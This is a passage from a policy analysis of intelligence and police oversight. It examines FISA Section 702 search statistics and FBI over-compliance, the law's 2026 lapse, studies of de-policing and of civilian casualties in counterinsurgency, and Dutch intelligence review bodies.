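The two counts differ because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) changed its method in the report covering 2022. It used to count every search. According to its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), it now counts each search term once, no matter how many employees use it or how often. The earlier figures still appear in critics' work, such as *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The new method lowers each total by between an eighth and two fifths, but the trend looks the same under both.

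Neither count measures how many Americans were searched. One person may have ten search terms, including a passport number and several email addresses. FBI employees can also run many searches at once in a batch job, and if one term out of 50 belongs to an American, the system counts all 50 as U.S. person queries. In the first half of 2021, batch jobs in a single investigation of foreign hackers trying to compromise American infrastructure accounted for most of that year's rise, which makes 2021 a poor starting point. The fall from three million to a few thousand is arithmetically correct, but comparing 2022 with 2020 is fairer and shows a drop of 86 percent.

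Most of the decline in FBI searches, in absolute terms, happened before Congress acted. In June 2021 the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for batch searches. That year it also stopped including Section 702 data by default when employees looked up a name in its databases, so they now have to choose to include it. The new default probably harmed investigations the least of these reforms, because many of the searches it eliminated were ones nobody had specifically meant to run.

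The 2024 act mostly wrote existing FBI policies into law, but it added a requirement that a supervisor or lawyer approve every U.S. person query in advance. The bureau went further and accepted approval only from lawyers. The act also ordered the Justice Department to audit each query within 180 days. The number of queries counted for 2024 was 90 percent lower than for 2023, although nearly five months of the 2024 reporting year had passed before the act took effect.

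A decline in foreign surveillance cannot explain such a drop in the FBI's searches, because the number of foreign targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, which follow their own search procedures, more than doubled their use of search terms associated with Americans, from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,845 in 2024, the year the FBI's searches almost disappeared. These agencies are an imperfect comparison group because their work is mainly foreign and the FBI's is mainly domestic. ODNI attributes the bureau's low numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to "individual caution" about carrying out the reforms.

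### Compliance, and the fear of missing a threat

In the year after the act took effect, the National Security Division reviewed about 9,089 U.S. person queries. This exceeds the published totals because it counts searches rather than distinct terms and covers a different twelve months. The lawyers judged 127 of the queries improper, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Only 68 failed the legal standard itself, and most of those involved typing errors or a forgotten filter. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier had apparently stopped, but declined to say that one good year proved the problem was over. Its staff relied on the division's legal judgments and did not recheck individual searches.

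The figure also leaves out a category of searches. In August 2024 the division learned that FBI employees were using an "advanced filter" to pick an American from a list of people in contact with a foreign target and then read that person's messages. The bureau had not treated these searches as queries, so it had not counted them, and employees had probably not sought approval for them. The division lacked the historical data to check whether the searches were proper. The FBI did not disable the tool until early 2025, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. The totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore too low by an unknown amount. Some of the rise in 2025 may have come from employees switching to searches that the bureau counts after they lost the filter.

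Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general they were highly concerned about the decline. They feared that employees were no longer running searches they should run, and that the bureau could miss critical information about a threat as a result. Some described colleagues who decided that "the juice is not worth the squeeze." They attributed this to the paperwork, repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and a belief that the bureau would punish honest mistakes.

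This is over-compliance much as Goldsmith described it, and the record on punishment suggests that employees feared it much more than the risk warranted. Between June 2023, when the FBI introduced its penalties, and the inspector general's review, officials referred one employee for investigation of reckless or intentional misconduct, and none since the 2024 act. The fear had some basis, because employees could still lose access to the data or have to repeat their training for lesser errors.

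However, none of the witnesses who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves; they had heard about reluctance from colleagues. Neither the FBI, nor the National Security Division, nor the inspector general had analyzed why the numbers fell. The FBI's leaders took the risk seriously. When the act passed, Paul Abbate, then the deputy director, told staff it was "imperative" to find all the threat information in the data while complying with the law.

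In 2023, two outside boards weighed the security value of Section 702 against its privacy risks. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board and its oversight arm called the program crucial to national security and thought it did not threaten civil liberties if the right culture and oversight were in place. The PCLOB also found the program valuable, and Congress adopted several of its proposals for reducing the privacy risks. A majority of the PCLOB's members wanted the special court to approve searches for Americans, but Congress did not require this. Both boards reported before the 90 percent fall, so neither could judge whether the FBI had begun to miss things.

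The Record reported that about 38 percent of the FBI's searches returned any Section 702 information in 2024, and about 28 percent in 2025. Applied to the published totals, those shares give a rough estimate of 2,100 successful searches in each year, which suggests that the 2025 increase came entirely from searches that found nothing. If employees had become so timid that they searched only when sure of success, the share that found something should be high and rising. ODNI adds that an empty result can be useful, because it may clear someone with the same name as a suspect.

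Unused emergency exceptions can be another sign of over-compliance. In the 2025 reporting year, the FBI ran no batch jobs under the provision that waives prior approval in an emergency, and no searches for evidence of a crime under the exception for threats to life. The totals don't show whether no emergency called for these exceptions or employees needed them and avoided using them.

Auditors could largely settle how much capability, if any, was lost by taking a sample of investigations in which nobody had searched the data, running the searches that the rules would have allowed, and counting how many turned up something important. The existing figures show a large fall in use and a plausible way it could have reduced capability, mainly in the last and steepest part of the decline, but they don't show how large the loss was.

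### One set of numbers, two readings

Supporters of the program treat the decline as proof that the 2024 reforms worked and see no need for more. ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet from early 2026, highlights the 94 percent drop since 2022. It also reports that 786 of the queries in 2025 were mainly meant to protect the American concerned, such as the victim of a hacking attempt, while 3,934 concerned people the FBI was already investigating. However, some of the officials who run the program regard the same decline as a danger.

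Critics argue in Just Security that the true number of FBI searches of Americans' messages is unknown and would matter little if it were known, because each search without a judge's approval violates the Fourth Amendment. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that such a search is a separate Fourth Amendment event from the original collection, and the trial judge later ruled that the searches in that case were unconstitutional. In 2024 a legislative amendment to require court approval for these searches failed in the House by one vote.

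The critics use the government's own numbers to dispute its claim that a warrant requirement would swamp the courts. They say that claim is harder to maintain now that the FBI runs a few thousand queries a year instead of hundreds of thousands. Most proposals would also let the FBI first check whether the American had been in contact with a target. By the critics' reading of official statistics, this would remove the need for a warrant in 62 to 98 percent of cases. On the rough estimate above, about 2,100 searches a year would still need one.

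Supporters of a warrant requirement also claim that judges would end the excessive caution. They argue that if a judge decided, the only penalty for a weak request would be a refusal, and the FBI could drop some of its internal checks. The history of the wall gives reason to doubt this, because the special court's sanctions made FBI staff more fearful. A warrant requirement could relieve employees of responsibility for the decision but still leave them responsible for every fact in the application. Whether it made them bolder or more timid would depend on how the court treated honest errors, which usage counts cannot predict.

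Supporters measure harm by the number of improper searches, so a compliance rate near 99 percent reassures them, but critics think the harm comes from searches that the rules allow. Audits cannot resolve this disagreement because auditors only check whether employees followed the existing rules.

### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 act renewed Section 702 for two years, so Congress had to take it up again in the spring of 2026. President Trump wanted an extension without changes. Roll Call reported that 20 House Republicans joined nearly all Democrats in April to block an 18-month version. Congress passed stopgaps instead. According to The Washington Stand, the House voted 261 to 111 on 30 April to move the deadline to 12 June, and the Senate agreed by voice vote.

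In exchange for that extension, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and longtime critic of the program, got the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to ask the administration to declassify a March 2026 opinion of the special court within 15 days. The Project On Government Oversight's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* describes the opinion as reportedly covering improper searches for Americans' information at the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. The administration missed the deadline, so legislators were debating the 2024 reforms while the court's latest findings on whether they had worked were still not public.

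A bipartisan group had the votes to renew Section 702 for three years with new safeguards until Trump named Bill Pulte, a mortgage official with no national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, according to Raw Story's *Republicans had the votes to save a critical law*, which relays reporting by Politico. The post matters because the director helps write the program's yearly certifications. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who usually defends the program, turned against renewal along with the rest of his state's delegation, according to Hagen (2026), *Himes, CT delegation oppose FISA over Trump's intelligence pick*.

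On 11 June a three-week extension failed in the House by 198 to 218, short of the two-thirds it needed under the fast-track procedure. Nineteen Republicans voted against it and seven Democrats voted for it, and three attempts to pass a short extension in the Senate failed the same day, according to KDIXIE's *House and Senate fail to pass short-term extension of FISA*. *Spy program set to expire as Congress rejects FISA extension* (Desjardins, 2026) reported that Trump announced that day that he would nominate Jay Clayton as the permanent director, but Congress still let the deadline pass. Six weeks earlier, a similar stopgap had received 63 more votes in the House. Privacy objections had not changed much since then, so the lost votes probably had more to do with who would run the program.

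Later efforts also stalled. Fox News' *Lawmakers scramble after Trump derails bid to revive key counterterrorism tool* quotes Senator Angus King of Maine, who thought that installing Clayton would have removed an obstacle and that the president had made a mistake. In July Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he would vote against Clayton, according to press reports compiled by the Senate Republican Leader's office.

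### What the lapse changed

Collection under Section 702 continued after the law expired on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the 2008 law keeps any existing order, authorization or directive in effect until its own expiration date. The special court reportedly approved the program for another year in March 2026, so agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. The expired law's rules still apply to those approvals, and the court still supervises them.

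The transition rules preserve communications companies' legal protection against customers' lawsuits, although some commentators expected companies to resist for fear that they had lost it. The government can also ask the court to order a company to comply and to hold it in contempt if it refuses. The court faced a similar argument in 2008, after a temporary predecessor of Section 702 had expired, and ruled that it could still enforce the earlier directives.

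The lapse immediately left the court without statutory authority to approve new categories of collection, such as the one for drug trafficking it approved in April 2025. It also repealed the neighboring sections that required probable cause before agencies could target Americans abroad, so a sunset clause that critics valued as a check on power also removed a protection. Unless Congress acts, the weaker pre-2008 rule, which required only the attorney general's approval, may return once existing orders expire.

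If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The attorney general can approve some surveillance for up to a year without a judge, but this mainly covers channels that only foreign powers use. The program had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, and many of them would presumably fail the stricter test.

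The politics reversed in November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Supporters of the program wanted to renew it before the new Congress met, and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Himes, who was in line to chair the House committee, now backed a quick renewal because he expected "a very different 702" in the new year. *Jim Himes Betrays Dems by Endorsing Trump's Surveillance Agenda* (Demand Progress, 2026) accused him of throwing away his party's leverage. Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them. As of 20 November, Congress had not voted.

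### What the deadline achieved

Expiry dates have repeatedly made Congress revisit Section 702. They led to the 2024 act, with its audits and approvals, and in 2026 they gave Wyden a way to demand a secret court opinion. But the FBI had already adopted many of the act's reforms under pressure from the special court and the Justice Department, and its searches fell most in 2021 and 2022, when no deadline was near. Routine audits and a court that could see the results changed the bureau's behavior more than the threat of expiry did.

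Congress also set one safeguard, the act's requirement that the Justice Department audit every U.S. person query, to expire no later than 20 April 2026. Meanwhile, the FBI eliminated the senior post heading its internal audit office. The office had never been fully staffed and expected to lose half its small workforce in 2026 when a contract ended. Coffee's warning about financial reform applies here, because the people who want a restriction tend to be watching less closely by the time it lapses.

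The lapse has barely begun to show what is lost when surveillance is restricted. Before the June deadline, Warner said that the country "couldn't go without 702" for six months, a remark that *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, from the Senate Republican Leader's office, used against his party. The first five months did not test that claim, because the agencies kept collecting throughout. The absence of an attack in that period therefore does not show that the program is dispensable, just as an attack would not have shown that the lapse was dangerous.

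The preparations may yield more useful evidence. On 6 June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, they asked for a list of targets on whom the United States might lose information, and for other ways of monitoring them. Such a list would come closer to measuring the value of Section 702 than any figure published so far. The senators also asked for a draft executive order, "if necessary," authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. A president would then be conducting surveillance on his own authority, as George W. Bush did in 2001 after deciding that the law did not give him enough power.

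## What statistical studies show about restraint in policing and war

Intelligence agencies fail too rarely and too secretly for anyone to compare their failure rates under strict and loose rules. Police departments and armies leave better records. American cities count crimes month by month, and coalition forces in Afghanistan and Iraq logged clashes and civilian deaths. Researchers have used these counts to estimate how crime changes when outsiders investigate the police, and how insurgent attacks change when soldiers kill civilians.

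### Investigating the police with and without a scandal

In 1994 Congress let the Justice Department investigate local police forces for a "pattern or practice" of unlawful conduct, and the department has since opened more than 70 cases. Its staff review a force's records, training and policies, and may ride along with officers. If they find violations, the city often agrees to reforms in a consent decree, which a court enforces with the help of an independent monitor.

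In *Policing the Police* (2020), the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer estimated how these investigations, and similar ones by states, affected crime. They compared crime before and after each investigation with crime in cities whose police were not under investigation. Most investigations did not follow a famous killing, and homicides and total crime fell on average after those. Both rose sharply in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Ferguson and Riverside, where the investigation followed a death at police hands that had gone "viral." Devi and Fryer estimated that these five cities had almost 900 excess homicides and almost 34,000 excess felonies over two years.

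Devi and Fryer's leading explanation is that officers abruptly stopped doing much of their work. In Chicago, contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90 percent in the month after the announcement. They fell by 54 percent in Riverside, and in St. Louis, next to Ferguson, activities officers began on their own initiative fell by 46 percent. Devi and Fryer also considered a loss of community trust and the strictness of the consent decrees, but found neither fit the data. Where no viral death preceded the announcement, the amount of policing did not change.

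This is the closest statistical test of whether oversight does more damage when it follows a scandal, and the difference is large. However, it rests on only five cities, and Chicago is by far the biggest. In all five, public anger coincided with the investigation, so comparing the two groups cannot by itself separate the effects of anger from those of oversight.

Ba and Rivera (2019), in *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, separated the effects of oversight from those of public outrage in Chicago. Unexpected court rulings had increased oversight of the city's officers, and the police union warned its members in memos, but the public hardly noticed. Serious complaints against officers fell, while crime and police activity stayed the same. After a major scandal there, crime rose and officers made fewer stops. In a later version, included in the doctoral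 thesis *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023), Rivera concludes that earlier studies had attributed some of the effects of outrage to oversight.

*Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022), another Chicago study, supports the same conclusion. The police assigned complaints to supervising investigators almost at random, and some supervisors pursued far more cases than others. Before a scandal, officers whose complaints went to a demanding supervisor went on to make more arrests. After the scandal, the effect reversed. The near-random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of cities, and the reversal fits Goldsmith's view that officials' fear depends on the political climate as well as on the rules.

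Officers can also make fewer stops without crime rising. Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety*, studied the federal investigation of Seattle's police, which the Justice Department announced in March 2011 amid little public outrage. He compared neighborhoods where policing changed by different amounts, and also compared Seattle with other cities. Officer-initiated stops fell 24 percent, but serious crime did not detectably change, and Campbell could rule out an increase of more than 2 to 3 percent.

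Seattle's officers were selective about which stops they cut. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55 percent of stops before the investigation but over 90 percent of the reduction. Officers also wrote arrest reports that were 26 percent longer, probably to protect themselves. Evidence from one city cannot settle the question, and Seattle was much less violent than Baltimore or Chicago, where a similar reduction in stops might have done more harm.

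The broadest comparisons are by Rushin and Edwards. Their *De-Policing* (2017) found that some crime rates rose after federal intervention, mostly in the first years. Edwards and Rushin (2025), using updated methods and a much larger dataset, found no evidence that officers had withdrawn, and found that some years after the intervention crime had fallen relative to the comparison cities. This reversal is a reason to distrust any single estimate in this field, including Devi and Fryer's, which predates it. But Devi and Fryer's claim is about a few disasters, which an average over dozens of interventions could hide.

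Li Sian Goh's research, summarized by LSE (2020), found 29 percent fewer deaths at police hands where a court had appointed a monitor, and no significant change under consent decrees without one. Deaths rose by 85 percent in forces that received only a letter of technical advice. A letter seems unlikely to have caused that increase, so the forces that received one may have differed from the start, and so may the forces with monitors.

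These results apply only partly to intelligence agencies. Police officers who make fewer stops still deter crime by being on the street, but nothing replaces the searches an FBI analyst stops running. Police forces also learn within months whether crime has risen, while an agency might wait decades for the emergency that exposes a mistake. The findings on scandal apply better, because they concern how officials react to scrutiny. In Seattle, the stops that officers dropped under calm scrutiny were mostly of little value. The FBI never analyzed whether the same was true of the searches its staff stopped running after 2022.

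### The dispute over Chicago's street stops

Homicides in Chicago rose 57 percent, from 480 in 2015 to 754 in 2016. Among other large cities in the region, only Louisville saw a comparable increase, and the rest of Illinois did not. Over the same months, Chicago's police almost gave up stopping people on the street, and a long argument followed about whether an agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was to blame.

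| Date | Event in Chicago |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | A police officer shoots and kills Laquan McDonald, aged 17 |
| April 2015 | The city council approves a $5 million settlement with McDonald's family |
| August 2015 | The police and the ACLU sign an agreement on street stops |
| 24 November 2015 | Prosecutors charge the officer with murder; the city releases video of him firing 16 shots |
| 1 December 2015 | The mayor fires the police superintendent |
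| Early December 2015 | The Justice Department opens its investigation |
| December 2015 to January 2016 | Monthly stops fall from 40,000 or more to about 10,000 |

Cassell and Fowles (2018), in *What Caused the 2016 Chicago Homicide Spike*, attributed the spike to a fall in police stops, and the fall in stops to the agreement. They used a regression, which estimates how one quantity moves with another while holding other measured factors constant. Their data covered the 60 months from 2012 to 2016 and included temperature, unemployment, emergency calls, several kinds of arrest, and homicides elsewhere in Illinois. They estimated that about one more person was killed for every 2,100 stops the police did not make, or roughly 245 extra killings in 2016. Adding homicides in nine other Midwestern cities barely changed the result.

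The proposed mechanism is that stops take illegal guns off the street and discourage people from carrying them, so gun crime should rise most when stops end. Fatal shootings did rise by 66 percent and property crime by only 8 percent, but robberies and aggravated assaults also rose by more than 20 percent.

The main weakness is that stops collapsed only once, within weeks of the video, the firing and the federal investigation. A regression on a single abrupt change will attribute the effect to whichever of its variables changed at that moment, and those events were not among them. Another of the results shows how easily such estimates can mislead. Months with more homicide arrests had more homicides, presumably because killings lead to arrests and not the reverse. Cassell and Fowles acknowledged that problem and showed that their finding did not depend on the arrest figures.

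They gave three reasons to doubt that the video explained the killings: Chicagoans had known for months that the shooting was improper, emergency calls did not drop sharply when the footage appeared, and protest faded while the killing continued. They also argued that if the scandal did demoralize officers, it probably still caused deaths by reducing stops. That argument supports their estimate for stops but greatly weakens the case against the agreement, because the scandal would then have helped cause the drop in stops. Gorner reported in the *Chicago Tribune* that crime experts discounted the finding, mainly because the study dismissed the scandal's role.

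New York is the hardest case for them to explain. Its police made 686,000 stops in the busiest year that one research team studied, and later made almost none. If one person had died there for every 2,100 stops not made, New York would have had more than 300 extra killings a year. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Gun Violence in Chicago 2016* points out that gun violence in New York did not increase, and Campbell cites research finding no rise in serious crime. Pacific Standard's *Jeff Sessions Claims the ACLU Caused a Spike in Chicago Homicides* adds that Philadelphia and Seattle also limited stops without a surge, and that traffic stops in Chicago doubled as street stops fell.

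Cassell and Fowles replied that New York was exceptional, partly because Chicago is more segregated, and preferred to compare Chicago with the 17 cities in Rushin and Edwards's 2017 study. Rushin and Edwards's later work has removed most of the support that comparison gave. A 2017 National Academy of Sciences review offers a more modest defense of street stops. It found that focused programs that included stops reduced crime in the places they targeted, while results for citywide stops were mixed.

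The critics' claims also vary in quality. Lewis (2017), in *Gathering Clouds*, argued that homicides had begun rising by mid-2015 at the latest, before stops fell. Lewis is probably wrong about the main increase, since Cassell and Fowles's data show a break around November 2015 and the Crime Lab saw no sign of a surge as late as December. The Crime Lab declined to take a side on the cause because, according to UChicago News' *UChicago Crime Lab releases 2016 gun violence report*, it found no basis in the evidence for clear conclusions about the role of policing.

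The agreement's requirements matter more for intelligence agencies than the exact number of deaths. According to the Illinois Answers Project, the police promised to document each stop more thoroughly and to train officers to stop people only on reasonable suspicion of a crime, which the Constitution already required. Sheley, of the ACLU of Illinois, argues that the agreement therefore did not restrict stops any further and only made officers explain them. If that is correct, either most of the earlier stops had been unlawful or officers gave up a great many lawful ones. Zachary Fardon, the federal prosecutor in Chicago, thought many officers had become "scared and demoralized," and listed the agreement, the video, the lack of a superintendent and the investigation among the reasons. The paperwork alone cannot explain the collapse in stops, just as the text of the 1995 procedures could not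 explain the wall.

### Civilian deaths and insurgent attacks

Researchers study whether restraint in policing leads to more deaths. In counterinsurgency, restraint might protect the soldiers who practice it, because insurgents depend on civilians, who resent being bombed.

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) used military records to test how civilian casualties affected later violence. The Afghan data covered 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes (PRI, 2013). After each incident in which international forces killed or injured civilians, there were on average about six more clashes in the surrounding area than there otherwise would have been.

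Condra and colleagues concluded that the deaths had helped insurgents recruit people nearby, because attacks rose only over the longer run and a stray air strike did not provoke attacks in other districts. If villagers had simply stopped informing on insurgents, attacks should have risen at once. If insurgent propaganda had been responsible, attacks should have risen in other districts too.

Soldiers kill civilians mostly where fighting is already heavy, which could produce the same pattern without any revenge. The researchers therefore compared districts with similar past trends in violence. This accounts for a district's history, but not for the possibility that commanders expected an offensive and tried to disrupt it. The response was local and delayed, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

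The evidence from Iraq is less consistent. Condra and colleagues found no reaction there similar to the one in Afghanistan, but Condra and Shapiro's 2012 study found that insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. Shapiro (2014) summarized that study for a general audience in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*. The Iraqi result seems to depend on how researchers set up the comparison, so the Afghan figure of six clashes should not serve as a rule for other wars.

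Researchers later found more direct evidence in the tips civilians gave soldiers. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, by Shaver and Shapiro, used declassified records from Iraq to show that tips became scarcer after coalition forces accidentally killed civilians and more common after insurgents did. The changes were small. In their 2017 Foreign Affairs article, *The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties*, they estimated the increase after insurgent killings at about one additional tip. Wright, Condra and colleagues found in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing* that Afghans also gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents harmed civilians.

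Chechnya is the main counterexample. In 2009 the political scientist Jason Lyall compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled roughly at random with similar villages it had not. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Because the shelling was close to random, this comparison is cleaner than the Afghan one. It shows that brutality can suppress attacks in some wars, at least locally. The gains from restraint may depend on whether civilians have another side to turn to.

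### The 2009 limits on air strikes in Afghanistan

Shaver and Shapiro (2017) note that American officials cited the loss of civilians' cooperation as one reason for tightening the rules of engagement in Afghanistan in 2009. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, issued the order that July. It told leaders to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be, unless troops had no other way to defend themselves.

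Soldiers complained that holding their fire put them in greater danger. In a June 2010 profile of McChrystal for *Rolling Stone*, Michael Hastings described a platoon near Kandahar whose written rules limited it to patrolling where it was reasonably sure of not having to fight. According to Hastings, McChrystal had not intended this, and the rules had been distorted as they passed down the chain of command. Commanders had over-complied, and their soldiers bore the risk. McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, reissued the order in August 2010 and prohibited subordinates from tightening it without his approval. In 2024, by contrast, the FBI made the approval rule for its searches stricter than the statute.

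The effects of the order are hard to isolate. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted about half as many civilian deaths from air strikes in 2010 as in 2009, even though the war had intensified, so the order probably saved civilian lives. More American troops died in 2010 than in 2009, but many more were serving there and they were moving into insurgent-held areas, so the totals cannot show whether the order made any given patrol more dangerous.

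The Afghan estimate suggests why soldiers and statisticians could disagree without either being wrong. A platoon that cannot get an air strike faces the danger immediately. If the restraint prevents a civilian death, the six clashes it averts would have happened months later and mostly involved other soldiers. A commander who considers both effects may favor the limit, but only if the forbidden strikes would often have killed civilians. If they rarely would have, the platoon takes on extra risk for almost no benefit.

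Among secret agencies, these findings apply best to the CIA when it uses armed drones or depends on local informants, because the people it harms know who to blame and can withhold help. But people cannot retaliate against wiretapping they don't know about. Telephone companies and foreign partners may become less willing to cooperate with an agency that eavesdrops too widely, but only after the eavesdropping is exposed.

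## How other democracies' reforms affected their agencies

The Netherlands, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and Israel have also rewritten their intelligence laws after abuses or leaks became public. The laws differ in who must approve an operation and when. The Dutch case is the most useful because the country's oversight bodies publish how many requests they refuse and how long they take to decide.

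### The Dutch law of 2017

A 2002 law let the Netherlands' civilian and military intelligence agencies, the AIVD and the MIVD, intercept radio and satellite traffic in bulk, but not traffic on internet cables. The government was already reviewing that law when Edward Snowden's disclosures began in 2013, so the reform was meant to fill a gap in the agencies' powers as well as respond to the scandal. The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 let both agencies intercept communications in bulk and hack third parties to reach a target (Eijkman, van Eijk and van Schaik 2018, *Dutch National Security Reform Under Review*). In an advisory referendum in March 2018, slightly more voters rejected the law than supported it, but it took effect in May after the government promised some extra safeguards.

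The main safeguard is a review board, the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB). Two of its three members have long experience in the judiciary and the third is a technical expert. Suppose the MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, wants to hack a server that Russian hackers are using. The defense minister must approve the request before it goes to the TIB. The board checks that the hack is necessary and as targeted as possible, that its harm is proportionate to its purpose, that no milder method would work, and that the paperwork meets the law's formal requirements. If the board finds the minister's approval unlawful, the hack cannot go ahead. Approval usually lasts three months, and every extension goes through the same steps.

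The law has an emergency exception for operations that must start within seven days. The minister can approve these operations orally, and the agency can begin immediately. The agency must then promptly send the TIB a written request, and if the TIB finds the approval unlawful, the agency may have to destroy everything it collected.

The TIB reviewed 4,615 requests in 2025 and decided about 96 percent of them within a week of the minister's approval. It ruled 206 unlawful, or 4.5 percent. The agencies revised and resubmitted most of those, often with a narrower target, and the board then approved nearly 70 percent of the 206. That left 60 requests, about one a week, that the agencies dropped or that the board refused again. Some of these involved people or companies that were not suspected but might have information about someone who was.

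Some refusals were the agencies' own fault. The board classed more than a quarter of the AIVD's rejected requests as avoidable, blaming missing information and similar carelessness, and linked them partly to the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking. The figures don't include operations that officers never proposed because they expected a refusal. The same gap made the CIA's record on informants hard to interpret.

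The Dutch agencies used the emergency exception in 2.9 percent of requests in 2025, or roughly 130 times, down from 5.7 percent in 2023. In four of the 2025 cases the board found that they should not have used it, but it imposed no consequences. If officers face little consequence for an honest misjudgment about urgency, they have less reason to avoid the exception, so over-compliance is probably less of a problem in the Dutch procedure than it was in the FBI's searches.

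### The complaint about foreign hackers

The agencies still argued that the law was slowing them down, particularly against hackers working for Russia and China. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Operational effectiveness of the AIVD and MIVD under pressure* (2021) independently supports part of this complaint. It found that the government and parliament had given too little attention to how the agencies would carry out the law. Setting up the new privacy safeguards took staff time away from investigations. This loss came from the workload, not from a prohibition or officials' fear, and a government can reduce that workload by hiring people or planning the change better.

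Hacking was a valuable power before the board existed. The CTIVD, the committee that supervises the agencies during and after operations, examined dozens of hacks from 2015. Its *Review report 53* (2017) found that the vast majority were lawful and that most had produced results for national security that the agencies could not have obtained any other way. Delaying such operations could therefore do real harm, but the system approved nearly all requests within a week and allowed an immediate start in an emergency, so it delayed few of them for long.

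The stronger part of the complaint concerned operations that change as they go. If the Russian group moves to another server, the agency may need a new request, and the group may have moved again by the time it is approved. The agencies also have to sample internet cables to learn which ones carry useful traffic, but the 2017 law required them to justify each channel they sampled before they knew what was in it.

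### The temporary law of 2024

Parliament responded with a temporary law, which took effect on 1 July 2024, expires after four years, and covers investigations of countries that run offensive hacking programs against the Netherlands. Under the law, the agencies no longer have to justify each channel they sample, and they can add a target's new servers or accounts to a running operation without a new request to the TIB. Instead, the CTIVD supervises the additions and can order the agencies to stop an operation or destroy data.

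The ministers can now appeal a binding decision by either body to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The law also lets the agencies keep a large dataset, whatever the investigation, for an extra year at a time if they can justify it, subject to the CTIVD's binding supervision.

In its reply to the draft law, *Reactie op het concept wetsvoorstel Tijdelijke wet onderzoek AIVD en MIVD* (2022), the TIB warned that moving control from one body to the other would require much closer cooperation between them. The final law allowed the two bodies to share information.

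The CTIVD was not ready when the law took effect. The government had promised it ten extra staff positions in 2022 but had not provided the offices they needed. CTIVD (2025) reported that it moved into a second building in April 2025 and began full supervision that October. The TIB would not approve requests under the new law unless the CTIVD could supervise the operations, so the shortage of supervisors delayed the agencies' use of some powers that parliament had already agreed to give them.

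Supervision during operations has worked mainly through the threat of binding action. By December 2025 the CTIVD had never issued a binding finding that an agency had broken the new law. It said milder interventions had been enough, and carried more weight because both sides knew it could go further.

### Disagreement about the results

The interior and defense ministers reviewed the temporary law in December 2025 in *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (Rijkaart and Brekelmans, 2025). They reported that the law had given the agencies a better view of hostile states and made them faster, but thought it was too early to say whether it had met its aims. Their evidence for these effects came from interviews inside the two agencies, which had asked for the law.

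The TIB was less impressed. When an agency asks to extend an operation, it has to tell the board what the operation has produced. TIB (2025) reported that hacks under the temporary law had not produced the significant extra results the agencies had predicted, although the full effects were not yet clear. The board was especially doubtful about cable interception. In 2025 the agencies tapped more points on the network and put more staff on the results. In some investigations, interception produced results somewhat comparable to those of a targeted hack, but in others it seemed to produce nothing while other methods made progress.

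The board sees only what the agencies report in their requests, and it may miss the value of a clue that becomes useful years later. But it has less reason than the agencies to exaggerate the benefits of the new powers, and it reviewed the results of each operation. Only 70 of the 4,615 requests in 2025 invoked the law, and the board refused three of those 70, about the same share as for all requests.

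The law also slowed some operations. Because a minister could now appeal, the board had to write out every legal element of a decision, even the undisputed ones. The ministers said a few decisions took more than four weeks and suggested a legal deadline. In one case the TIB expected to rule against extending an operation that had been running for years. It did not want the operation to stop during an appeal, so it suggested that the agency file the request under the 2017 law instead, and then approved the request.

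Ministers have used the right of appeal once. The defense minister won that case in May 2025 because the board had misunderstood how much data the minister meant to collect and how the MIVD would reduce it.

The most complete loss of capability is in automated analysis of data from bulk interception. The temporary law provides for this analysis, but the agencies had not used it by December 2025, because they and the two oversight bodies disagreed about what an article in the 2017 law means.

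An older promise also caused the kind of trouble that Collingridge's dilemma predicts. After the referendum, the interior minister agreed that the agencies would filter out traffic from popular download and streaming services such as Netflix, Spotify and BitTorrent before anyone analyzed it. The agencies later found that hostile hackers used such services. Parliament lifted the filter for investigations under the temporary law, but running two collection systems side by side proved impractical, so the agencies kept filtering everything. In December 2025 the ministers announced that they would drop the filter for all investigations once parliament had debated the change.

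### The bill of 2026

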